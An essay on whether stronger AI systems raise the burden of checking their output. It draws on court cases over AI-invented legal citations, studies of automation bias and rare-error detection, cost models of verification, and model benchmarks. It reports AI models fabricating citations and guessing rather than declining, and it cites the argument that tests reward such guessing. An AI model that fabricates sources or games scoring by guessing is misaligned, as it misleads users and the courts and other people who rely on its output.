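# Does safe use of stronger AI require more expert users?

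## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Anyone who uses an AI system to write code, answer a medical question or draft a legal document has to decide whether the output is good enough to act on. The verification burden is the time and skill needed to make that decision. As AI systems improve, the burden could fall, because mistakes become rarer and other software can look for many of them. It could also rise, because people hand over harder tasks and the remaining mistakes look more like competent work. If it rises, safe use of stronger AI might require more expert users, and there would be a case for tying access to qualifications.

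A federal lawsuit in North Carolina shows how a mistake can look like competent work. Derence Fivehouse sued the US Department of Defense over a change to the medication that its health programme covers. The government's lawyer, Rudy Renfer, accidentally saved another document over his draft of a brief, panicked, and used a generative AI tool to catch up. He did not check the result. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina went through the brief's faults, each of which concerns a real case. Renfer had cited *Ohio Valley Environmental Coalition v. Aracoma Coal Co.*, a 2009 appeals decision, for the point that "mere allegations" cannot rebut the presumption that an agency's record is complete. The decision does not contain that phrase or discuss that presumption. Another citation pointed to pages 295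 and 296 of an opinion that ends on page 295.

A reader who looked up *Ohio Valley* by name would have found a real decision of the right court. The argument might not have sounded odd to a specialist either, since the judge accepted that the brief's legal contentions were valid, although the quotations and holdings offered in support of them were not. Renfer, who had a 30-year career behind him, could have found the errors by opening the opinions. But it was Fivehouse, representing himself, who found them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing*, and the judge then confirmed them. The episode doesn't prove that laypeople can find such errors, because a person who appears without a lawyer may still have legal training.

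### Three claims in one question

Whether stronger AI requires more expert users depends on three claims. The workload claim is that the total amount of checking rises with capability. The skill claim is that each check takes more skill than before. The user claim is that the person operating the AI has to be the one with that skill. Any of them can be true while the other two are false.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents the strongest recent version of the workload claim. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the result still depends on human time. The gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and firms find it profitable to use unverified output. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that humans will continue to do the checking. Catalini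 and colleagues defend that assumption by arguing that an AI system used to check another will miss the same errors, which needs to be tested by experiment.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a simpler calculation of the share of outputs that gets checked. Suppose mechanical tests cover a share *m* of all outputs, people have *V* hours for checking, and each of *G* outputs takes *κ* hours to check. When *V* is less than the *κG* hours needed to check everything, the checked share is *m* + (1 − *m*) × *V*/(*κG*). For illustration, if *m* is 20 percent, people have 100 hours, and each output takes half an hour, then people and tests together cover 60 percent of 400 outputs but only 40 percent of 800. The checked share falls even though the outputs are no less reliable and each check is no harder. If the only errors were citations to invented legal cases, enough clerks with a database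 could find them all. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) already sees the checking load rising in legal drafting. Newer models put more citations into each document, so the work would grow even if a smaller share of them were false.

The skill claim concerns the kind of error that remains. A hallucinated citation, an AI-produced reference to a source that does not exist, can be caught by a bounded check, which is a test that settles correctness by a short fixed procedure, in this case a lookup. Other legal mistakes can't be settled this way, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) gives a remedy for each type. A careful read of the opinion shows when a real case does not support the point. A citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision, shows when a case is no longer good law. For an argument that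 concedes too much, the only remedy Hicks gives is a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

As lookups become routine, the remaining errors are increasingly those that take reading or judgement to catch. Judge F. Kay Behm of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan warned of this in *Seither & Cherry Quad Cities, Inc. v. Oakland Automation, LLC* (2025), where the lawyers had cited real cases with false quotations or holdings. She added that readers may check a citation less closely when they recognize the case name.

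In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) measured the difference for AI checkers. Verma took genuine citations from court opinions and briefs and corrupted some of them, either by substituting a different case or by changing only the page number. These are planted errors, mistakes that researchers insert to measure who notices them. A checker's catch rate is the share of wrong outputs it identifies as wrong. The AI models caught 93 to 100 percent of the substitutes that came from an unrelated document. They caught 37 to 61 percent of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent of those in briefs. A checker can also reach a high catch rate by flagging too much. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in court opinions, 61 percent, but it also flagged 35 percent of the sound citations. Newer versions have since followed the newest models in the test, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude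 Opus 4.6.

An error that software misses may still be easy for a person to catch. Someone who turns to the cited page will often see that it deals with another subject, which takes more patience than expertise. Other errors may be hard to distinguish from poor legal reasoning, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit put it in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026). If software caught everything else and left a lawyer with two or three of those per brief, the skill claim would be true and the total workload would have fallen.

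*Lnu v. Blanche* also separates the user claim from the rest. A California immigration firm had unlicensed law graduates write its briefs. One of its attorneys, Mike Singh Sethi, signed briefs containing invented cases, and no licensed attorney had read the authorities. The court suspended him and a colleague for six months, largely because they had repeatedly misled the judges about the source of the errors. It also held that a lawyer breaks the rules when signing and filing such a brief, not when drafting it. The signer must therefore read the cases, regardless of who prompted the AI. The court added that this duty stays the same however legal technology develops.

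A self-represented litigant, a person who conducts a court case without a lawyer, both uses the AI and signs the filing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions for Filing Motions* (2025) reproduces a decision in which the court fined Michael Jarrus and his mother $300 each. Their filing cited real cases but overstated what those cases held. They had nobody else to check the filing before it reached the court, so they needed whatever knowledge the check required, even if AI output had become no harder to check than a year before.

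An expertise requirement is a rule that reserves access to an AI system, or the duty to check its output, for people with a qualification or demonstrated skill. The Ninth Circuit's rule is not an expertise requirement, because it applies to every filer. Sethi's firm came closer to such a requirement when it hired a licensed attorney to read everything its unlicensed writers produced.

"Expert" also has two meanings here. Domain expertise is knowledge of the output's subject, such as medicine, law or a particular code base, while tool experience is practice in using a particular AI system. Practice with a chatbot may teach someone that text it puts in quotation marks may not be a real quotation, but not what a court decided. Jarrus paid about $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus, which is a crude sign of tool experience, and a magistrate judge had warned him about AI, yet his filing still contained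 the chatbot's phrase "Here's the revised Paragraph 2". Renfer is the clearer case because he had the domain expertise but did not spend the time to apply it.

### Who can catch an error

The user has the first chance to catch a wrong output. If the user misses it, a colleague might catch it, then software, then the other side or another recipient, and finally the person harmed. An escaped error is a wrong output that passes every check and that someone then acts on. The number of escaped errors depends on the amount of output, how often it is wrong, and how often each check catches errors.

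In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the firm said that it banned generative AI and told its writers to check their citations, but the two attorneys admitted that they did not normally vet the writers' citations. Software could have caught the invented cases. The free lookup service that Hicks describes matches citations against more than 18 million in its database, but it cannot check whether a real case supports the point it is cited for.

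Liu and colleagues observe that when filers skip the check, the work passes to opposing lawyers, clerks and judges. That work costs money, and Behm ordered the lawyers in her case to reimburse the other side $1,485. Recipients also differ in what they catch. The government's lawyers did not flag the invented cases in *Lnu v. Blanche*. In a dispute between IBSpot.com and Lifetime Well, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania had found several kinds of faulty citation and begun drafting an order before the opposing side responded. The opposing side then flagged only one quotation. In *Jakes v. Youngblood* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, both the opponent and the judge noticed false quotations. Some were attributed to the judge's own earlier opinion in the same case, so the judge was unusually well placed to spot them.

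Sometimes everyone who could catch an error misses it. The ABA Journal describes a California dispute over shared custody of a dog, in which one side's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The other side's lawyer replied without noticing, then cited the same cases in a proposed order, which the trial court adopted. That lawyer's client, Joan Pablo Torres Campos, later challenged the decision on appeal. An expert user would have stopped the error at the start, but anyone who handled the letter would also have caught it by looking up the cases.

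### Bainbridge and the skilled operator

The idea that more capable machines require more skilled operators is older than AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can, leaving operators to monitor the machine and do whatever the designers could not automate. Because operators take over mainly when something has gone wrong and unusual actions are needed, Bainbridge concluded that the operator "needs to be more rather than less skilled". Yet manual skills fade without use, and knowledge of a process develops only through running it. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

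This is the skill claim in a setting where the workload claim is false, because the operator of a good plant has very little to do. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. She also pointed out that a computer may weigh more factors, and weigh them faster, than any operator can follow, so the operator can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable. Training does not obviously solve either problem. Bainbridge's paper supports having skilled people available to take over, but it gives reasons to doubt that they will notice when they need to. Several of her remedies were engineering changes, such as alarms and machines that "fail obviously".

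The analogy with today's AI is imperfect. A plant operator may have only seconds to act, whereas a lawyer can usually take the time to read the cases cited in a brief, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. However, when an AI plausibly misstates a real case, the error is far from obvious.

### Automation bias and complacency

Later researchers named the ways people fail as monitors. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Mosier and colleagues' definition, quoted in the hiring-software study *Michael is better than Mehmet*, covers commission errors, in which someone follows a wrong instruction from the system, and omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the system gave no alert. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment that found both.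 Correct alerts also greatly reduced prescribing errors in that experiment, so ignoring the software would not have solved the problem.

Automation complacency is the loss of vigilance that comes with using a system that usually works. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over. The effect of multitasking is less certain, since interruptions and task complexity made no difference in the prescribing experiment. Reliability matters more for the question of stronger AI, because if people catch a smaller share of a system's errors as it improves, some of the benefit of its lower error rate is lost, and in principle all of it could be.

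A user's confidence is also a poor guide to when a check is necessary. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* summarises a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. Their confidence rose with the AI even in cases where they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one.

Stein argues in *When the Machine Is Usually Right* that experts retain an independent standard for judging AI output, while lay users rely on how fluent it sounds. The essay is opinion and reports no measurements, but it implies that people with domain expertise should have higher catch rates than people without it, which researchers can test by planting errors in the output.

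### Programming, medicine and law

These fields suit such tests because mistakes come to light differently in each. A programmer can run executable tests that check code in seconds and require little expertise to run, but they cover only behaviour that somebody thought to test. In medicine, the outcome may arrive months later and have several possible causes, so a clinician often has to judge the advice on its merits. In law, an opponent is usually paid to find mistakes, and a judge reads both sides. Errors that would stay private elsewhere end up in public orders, and Hicks reports more than 2,000 such orders worldwide. They record only the errors that somebody caught, so they cannot by themselves show what proportion of errors is caught.

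## A model of checking: when stronger AI makes expert users more valuable

The value of an expert's check depends on how many errors the expert would stop that a novice would miss, and on what those errors would have cost. Suppose an AI system produces *N* outputs and a share *e* of them is wrong. The person checking has a catch rate of *d*, and each escaped error causes an average loss of *L*. That person misses a share 1 − *d* of the wrong outputs, so the expected loss is

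*N* × *e* × (1 − *d*) × *L*

Now let an expert with catch rate *dE* take over from a novice with catch rate *dN*. The expected loss falls by *N* × *e* × (*dE* − *dN*) × *L*. Dividing by *N* gives the saving on each output, and the expert is worth paying for when

*e* × (*dE* − *dN*) × *L* > extra cost of the expert's check

The formula is a simplification. It treats every output as either right or wrong, sets the effort of fixing a caught error to zero, and leaves out sound work that an over-cautious checker sends back.

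### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative. The stronger system makes a tenth as many errors, but they are subtler, so both checkers catch a smaller share of them.

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 10% | 1% |
| Novice's catch rate | 30% | 5% |
| Expert's catch rate | 80% | 50% |
| Errors that escape the novice | 70 | 9.5 |
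| Errors that escape the expert | 20 | 5 |
| Extra errors the expert stops | 50 | 4.5 |

The expert's catch rate is less than three times the novice's with the weaker system and ten times the novice's with the stronger one. But the stronger system leaves so few errors to find that the expert prevents only 4.5 more than the novice per 1,000 outputs, down from 50 with the weaker system. If the expert's check costs $25 more per output than the novice's, it pays for itself once an escaped error costs more than $500 with the weaker system, or about $5,600 with the stronger one.

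An organisation with a better tool will probably use it more, and for more important work. Suppose it produces ten times as many outputs and each escaped error does five times the damage. The expert then stops 45 errors that would escape a novice, which prevents as much damage as stopping 225 of the old ones. The expert's total value rises 4.5-fold, but it is spread over 10,000 outputs, so the value of each check falls by more than half. The organisation therefore has reason to spend more on experts overall and less on each output. Even with an expert checking everything, its expected losses rise from the equivalent of 20 old errors to 250.

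In this example, after a tenfold fall in the error rate, the case for an expert on each output gets stronger only if the loss per error grows more than fivefold. The gap between the two catch rates starts at 50 percentage points and can't exceed 100, so it can at most double, however subtle the remaining errors are.

If volume and stakes stay the same, the stronger system is safer with no checking than the weaker system is with an expert checking it. The stronger system makes 10 errors, while the expert misses 20 of the weaker system's errors. But if the error rate had fallen only from 10 to 4 percent, the drop in the expert's catch rate from 80 to 50 percent would have cancelled the whole gain.

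### How long a checker should look

Catch rates also depend on how much time the checker spends. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, finding it takes *t* minutes on average, and the chance of having found it after *V* minutes is 1 − exp(−*V*/*t*). With an error rate of *e*, the chance of finding an error in the first minute is therefore about *e*/*t*. Finding it saves *L* − *R* minutes, where *L* is the loss from an escaped error, now measured in minutes, and *R* is the repair time. Checking is worthwhile only if *e* is above *t*/(*L* − *R*). With a search time of 5 minutes, a repair time of 10 and a loss of 600, the threshold is about 0.85 percent.

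When the AI's error rate is above the threshold, a checker who knows that rate should keep looking until the chance that the draft contains a missed error has fallen to 0.85 percent. So as the AI improves, the checker stops sooner, and the rate of escaped errors stays the same until the AI's error rate drops below the threshold. Lijo finds that this exact result holds for the assumed search curve but not for some others.

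In this model, an expert is someone who finds errors faster. Suppose an expert takes 5 minutes on average to find an error and a novice takes 20. If 10 percent of outputs contain an error, then by Lijo's formulas the expert's advantage is about 24 minutes per output, counting checking, repairs and escaped errors but not the difference in pay. If the error rate is 1 percent, the novice should not check at all, the expert should check for less than a minute, and the advantage is about four seconds. If the error rate is 1 percent but an escaped error does ten times as much damage, the advantage is again about 24 minutes, so the stakes matter as much here as in the simpler formula.

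All of this assumes that checkers know how often the AI is wrong. Lijo calculates that someone who believes an AI is wrong 1 percent of the time, when it is really wrong 10 percent of the time, appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes once the extra missed errors are counted. In a small experiment, Lijo had an AI reviewer check briefs containing nine figures each. When told that the drafting AI made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed a wrong one in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may respond differently from an AI reviewer.

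Measuring the error rate also requires checking drafts. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.85 percent, someone would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. If only an expert can recognise the errors, an organisation needs experts to do this audit before it can establish that drafts no longer need expert checking.

The person who decides how long to check often does not bear the loss when the work fails. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. The employer loses more from a failure than the worker does. A more capable AI leads more workers to want to hand tasks over, including some who are poor at checking, and their work can get worse even though each is acting sensibly from their own point of view. In the main example,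 the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time and the worker 75 percent. Handing over without checking lowers the success rate only while the AI is less reliable than the worker, so the result applies when AI is good enough that people want to use it but not yet good enough to replace them on that task.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the expert panel on all 14 findings in 44.7 percent of cases. The AI alone did so in 36.8 percent, and the clinician using the AI did so in 39.5 percent, taking about two-thirds as long as when working alone. Huang and colleagues do not present the exercise as a test of the model, and one clinician's results can't confirm it.

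### Harder tasks and subtler errors

The error rate in the formula is the rate on the tasks people give the AI. If they give a better system harder work, the error rate may hardly fall, and the loss per error may rise. The expert's check then becomes more valuable even if catch rates stay the same.

Some evidence suggests that catch rates do change. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models answer problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge one another's answers. Errors from stronger models were harder to detect than errors from weaker ones. On harder problems, the checkers rejected correct answers more often but showed no consistent change in how well they recognised wrong ones. Checkers may therefore spend more time on false alarms when tasks are harder, and the simple formula ignores this extra time.

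Zhou and colleagues also measured how much of a stronger model's lead remains after checking. Gemma2-27B answered more problems correctly than the smaller Gemma2-9B, but the gap shrank by 75.7 percent when GPT-4o screened both models' answers. Much of the larger model's advantage evidently came from avoiding errors that a checker could have removed. These checkers were AI systems, and none is close to today's best, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about people reading a current system's output.

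The chance of catching an error also depends on its type. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compared how well people and AI models noticed omissions, contradictions and invented facts in chains of reasoning. Omissions were the hardest for both. Unlike a contradiction, a missing premise isn't visible in the text. If developers remove inventions and contradictions faster than omissions, the average catch rate will fall even if nobody becomes worse at checking. Domain experts should be better at catching omissions because they are more likely to know what a complete answer would contain.

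### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, where someone looks for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 percent. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the share of targets people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent.

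For AI output, that would mean reviewers catch 70 percent of errors instead of 93 percent, even though the errors are no more subtle. They would still miss fewer errors in total. Among 1,000 images, the searchers would miss 35 of 500 targets in the first condition and 3 of 10 in the second. Even a searcher who missed all 10 would miss fewer than 35. The low-prevalence effect can therefore cancel the benefit of a more reliable system only where the improvement in reliability is modest.

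Expertise does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners. One reason may be drifting attention, which knowing a subject well does not obviously prevent. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to it, based on 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials. If rarity lowers the expert's and the novice's catch rates in the same proportion, the gap between them narrows and hiring the expert becomes less valuable.

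Higher stakes may not restore the catch rate either. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, frequency influenced what people found more than reward did, although paying more for some targets than for others helped people find the rare ones. Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and searching in pairs, but only one improved detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That change added bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, and it also made people report more targets that weren't there.

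The comparison with AI output has limits. A baggage screener makes a quick judgement about an image, but someone checking a brief can follow a routine, such as opening every cited case, that works even when errors are rare. The effect is more worrying when checking means reading through a document and waiting for something to seem wrong.

### Tasks with and without a bounded check

If a bounded check exists and a novice and an expert both carry it out, they should catch nearly the same errors. The difference *dE* − *dN* is then close to zero, so an expert adds almost nothing, however large the loss from an error.

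Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, uses examples from university mathematics to distinguish bounded checks from unbounded ones. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. A student who could not have found one can still check a proposed answer by multiplying it by the matrix, so the check is bounded. Deciding whether a population's growth is better described by an exponential curve or by one that levels off is unbounded, because there is no such procedure for it. Osano argues that unbounded checks require about as much competence as doing the work, and often more, since a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid. The tasks for which AI is most useful tend to lack a bounded check. Osano concludes that people should delegate only what they can independently verify.

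Research that Osano cites supports part of this. Undergraduates who had to decide whether a proof was valid often did poorly, and some relied on its format and symbols rather than its logic. This shows that novices can be bad at unbounded checks, but not that a good checker has to be as skilled as a good author, and there are reasons to doubt that. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) notes that confirming a specific error can be easier than discovering one, so its method, OSVerify, splits the work into proposing possible errors and testing each proposal. OSVerify found mistakes in published research papers that the original authors confirmed.

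A reader who would never have spotted a flaw may recognise it once the software points it out. This lowers the skill that checking requires, but only when the software proposes the right error. If it proposes none, the reader still has to judge the whole argument.

Formal proof goes further, because an AI can write a mathematical proof that a program called a proof assistant checks line by line, rejecting invalid steps. *Automation and Validation* points out that the greater danger is then proving the wrong thing. It describes collision-avoidance software whose formal guarantee assumed that both aircraft flew at exactly constant speed and at exactly the same altitude. An expert would still have to notice that real aircraft do not fly this way. But an expert can examine an assumption once for all the outputs that rely on it, so the work per output may be small.

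How far such methods can spread is uncertain. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checkers which are accurate, easy to run and hard to game exist only in formal domains, namely proofs, running programs and the rules of games. Much of medicine and law falls outside these domains. But even a single legal brief contains some claims with a bounded check and some without, so an expert's value can differ from one sentence to the next.

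### Does verification become the scarce input?

In the economic model of Catalini and colleagues, the cost of verifying a result is

wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether a result is good, which is milliseconds for code that won't compile and years for a venture capital investment. Experience lets a checker foresee the outcome without waiting. Computing power drives down the cost of automation but does not appear in this formula. As computing power grows without limit, the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply approaches 100 percent, but human experience and budgets still limit the share that people can afford to check.

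Experts do not necessarily make checking cheaper in this model. If an expert works twice as fast as a novice but earns three times as much, each check costs 50 percent more. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect organisations to hire experts where the law or a regulator makes failure expensive, as in healthcare and finance, and to do without them where the harm is spread thinly or nobody enforces the rules. This agrees with the test at the start of the section, provided that *L* includes only the loss the organisation itself bears.

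The central assumption, that checking does not get cheaper as AI improves, is partly a matter of definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as verification only while nobody can reduce it to a measurable procedure. Once a unit test, a small program that checks one piece of code, can perform the check, they reclassify it as execution, so "verification" covers only the checking that still needs people. The important question is how much of that checking there is, and they accept that the amount can shrink. They give proteins and mathematical proofs as examples of results that people can check without understanding how the AI found them, and they recommend tools that show experts more quickly what an AI system has done.

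In an extension of the model, AI can do the checking at a cost that falls as computing power grows, but a large penalty for shared blind spots cancels much of the saving. Catalini and colleagues assume the size of that penalty rather than measure it.

A separate difficulty is that their core model fixes the budget for checking, so it doesn't shrink when the AI makes fewer mistakes. In the worked example, however, the most an organisation should pay for the expert's extra skill on each output fell by a factor of 11. Verification can be the scarce input that limits how much an organisation can safely produce, even though each check is worth less than before.

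Evidence from practice suggests that checking takes up a growing share of the work. When AI writes a draft almost instantly, most of the remaining time goes to reviewing it. Lijo calculates that in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, review time alone limits GPT-5's speed-up to 3.6 times if an expert reviews every output. In mathematics, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), "Verification has become the expensive step". In a survey of scientists cited in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), 46 percent of those who said AI saved them time used more than a quarter of the saved time to check its output. None of these findings shows that a given check now takes more work. Checking would take up a larger share of the total even if each check took somewhat less work than before, as long as the work of drafting had fallen by a larger proportion.

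Achim turns the argument of Catalini and colleagues into a model of scientific peer review, in which editors use a paper's ambition as a clue to its quality. When AI makes ambitious papers easy to produce, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones, and editors assign more of their reviewers' time to weak work. Past a certain point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, and reviewers may offer less of their time. If editors could observe quality directly, making papers easier to produce would not reduce verified knowledge or the time reviewers offer. The bottleneck in this model is identifying which work deserves attention, and Achim finds that better preliminary screening eases it.

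*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that reviewers must apply even very good checking tools to one paper at a time, so the effort of producing papers and the effort of checking them still scale differently. But the total time spent checking need not rise. If the number of papers grows tenfold and tools cut the time per check by 90 percent, the total stays the same. The paper's other argument is harder to answer. People can keep using unreliable systems after better ones appear, so a reviewer who doesn't know where a paper came from can't check it less carefully just because the best AI has improved.

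Experts also do not have to check everything. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) describes a two-stage approach in which a quick, imperfect screen covers all the material and scarce experts examine only what it selects. In the earlier example, the stronger system made ten errors in 1,000 outputs. If a quick screen selected 100 outputs containing eight of those errors, an expert who catches half of the errors they see would stop four by reading 100 outputs, compared with five by reading all 1,000. Errors would make up 8 percent of the outputs the expert reads instead of 1 percent, which might also make them easier to spot. The expert would never see the other two errors.

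## Tests across model generations: whether there is more to check

People tend to give better AI systems harder work, so the error rate in daily use can stay level even as the systems improve. Researchers control for this by giving older and newer models the same tasks. These tests show how the number and kind of errors change between models, but they don't measure how much more work people hand over as models improve.

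### Invented cases from eight ChatGPT models

In the most direct test, Liu and colleagues sent the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. They wrote each request by working backwards from a court filing that contained AI-invented citations to a prompt that could have produced it. One request is for a woman's objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that she not be allowed to sue without paying court fees. The prompt includes details of her household finances and an instruction to cite relevant cases.

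The answers contained more than 8,000 case citations. The researchers checked all of them in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and in Westlaw, a subscription service. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist, or if the volume and page number led to a case with a different name.

By this measure, the GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25 percent of their citations. The best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, hallucinated 1.23 percent, but GPT-5.1, more than a year later, hallucinated 6.57 percent. Comparing these last two is a little biased towards finding a rise, because the GPT-4o result is the lowest of the eight. But the p-value is 0.001, so that bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

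Eight models each answered 92 requests, producing 736 documents, which works out to an average of about 11 citations per document. The table shows how often a document with that many citations, or twice as many, would contain at least one hallucinated citation if the errors fell at random.

| Share of citations hallucinated | Documents affected, 11 citations each | Documents affected, 22 citations each |
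|---|---|---|
| 25% (GPT-3.5) | 96% | over 99% |
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o) | 13% | 24% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 53% | 78% |

Errors probably cluster in some documents, which would make the true shares smaller. But document length clearly matters, and Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document. A model that doubles its citations has to halve its error rate to keep the number of false citations per document the same.

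Anyone who looks up every citation has more work with the newer models, regardless of the hallucination rate. A lawyer who risks a sanction over a single invented case has little choice but to check them all. Where a missed error does less harm, Lijo's threshold applies, and a low enough error rate would justify checking less.

### Less famous cases

The GPT-4o models also cited less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations in other documents, which makes them landmarks that many lawyers would recognise. For GPT-4o models, the median was as low as 105. Liu and colleagues note that less famous cases may make arguments better tailored but are harder to verify.

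The GPT-4o models cited the widest range of cases in the test, and one of them also had the lowest hallucination rate, so a model can cite more obscure cases without inventing more. Someone checking that model's citations would have found fewer fakes than in GPT-3.5's, but would have recognised fewer of the real cases.

Obscure cases are harder to check partly because free databases have gaps. Liu and colleagues collected federal appeals briefs from before 2022, and CourtListener could not match 2,854 of the 27,949 distinct citations in them, or about 10 percent. Most of the unmatched citations used reference numbers specific to Westlaw or its competitor Lexis. Someone who relies on free tools can't easily tell a gap in the database from an invented case, and commercial providers routinely charge up to $100 per query. In this respect, checking obscure cases requires a subscription more than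 legal training.

### How far the legal results reach

All eight models had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The experiment therefore shows what a self-represented litigant would probably have got at the time, but a paying user could have chosen a stronger model. It stops in late 2025, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since. The requests came from filings that had already gone wrong, so they may be harder for AI than ordinary legal drafting.

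The definition of a hallucination matters more for the skill claim. Liu and colleagues counted a real case as correct even if it was cited for something it does not support, so they describe their rates as a lower bound. If a newer model replaced ten invented cases with ten misread real ones, its measured hallucination rate would fall, but checking its work would become harder because someone would have to read the ten opinions instead of just looking up whether the cases exist.

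Tools that search a legal database before answering should invent fewer cases, but early versions still made many errors. In a preregistered evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries, although their makers had marketed some as hallucination-free. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports these figures along with a separate finding of at least 58 percent for general-purpose models. These percentages don't show whether legal tools do better than GPT-5.1, because they are shares of queries, and one query can produce several claims.

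### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

When a model lacks the answer to a question, it can either guess or decline to answer. A wrong guess creates an error that somebody has to find, while declining only means that the user has to look elsewhere. How often the model guesses in these cases therefore affects the verification burden, separately from how many questions it can answer.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis tests models with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on a broad range of topics. Its hallucination rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and is the share of those that it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the rate fell from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, so the newer model gave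 fewer wrong answers.

The next release did not continue the trend. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, up from 51 percent, though part of the rise may come from a revision to the AA-Omniscience test. The differences between companies are much larger. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on 50 percent of the questions it could not answer, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 11 percent and Gemini 4 Argon on 4 percent.

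A more knowledgeable model can need more checking than a less knowledgeable one. GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on this test, despite its high guessing rate. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59 percent of the rest. About 24 of its answers are wrong, or about 28 percent of those it gives. Another model answers 50 correctly and guesses on 4 percent of the rest. It gives 2 wrong answers, about 4 percent of its total, and leaves 48 questions unanswered. Although the first model gets more questions right, it is worse for users who can't tell which answers are wrong.

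Demir tested the same tendency on case law with a modified version of CaseHOLD. In the original test, the model sees a passage from a court opinion with the summary of what a cited case held removed, and must choose the right summary from five. Demir replaced the right summary with one from another case in 1,670 of 5,314 items and added the option "none of these". Six text-generating models still picked a summary in 38 to 86 percent of the altered items. In a brief, each such choice would cite a real case for the wrong point, an error that can't be caught by checking whether the case exists.

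GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the six models, did worst, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best. This is only weak evidence that newer models guess less, because the models came from different companies. Most were also small and cheap, and Demir ran the ones with adjustable reasoning near their lowest setting, so a leading model with more time to reason might do better.

A more cautious system can also reject more right answers. Jev, the most cautious system in Demir's test, gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. It picked a wrong summary in 30 percent of the altered items, but it also chose "none of these" in 26 percent of the items that contained the right answer. The text-generating models wrongly rejected the right answer less than 8 percent of the time. A lawyer using Jev would have fewer false citations to catch but would do more needless research.

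Models may keep guessing because tests reward it. Demir cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that when a test counts only correct answers, a model can gain by guessing but gets no credit for admitting doubt. If so, the guessing rate depends partly on what developers reward, and more capable models will not necessarily guess less.

### Security flaws in generated code

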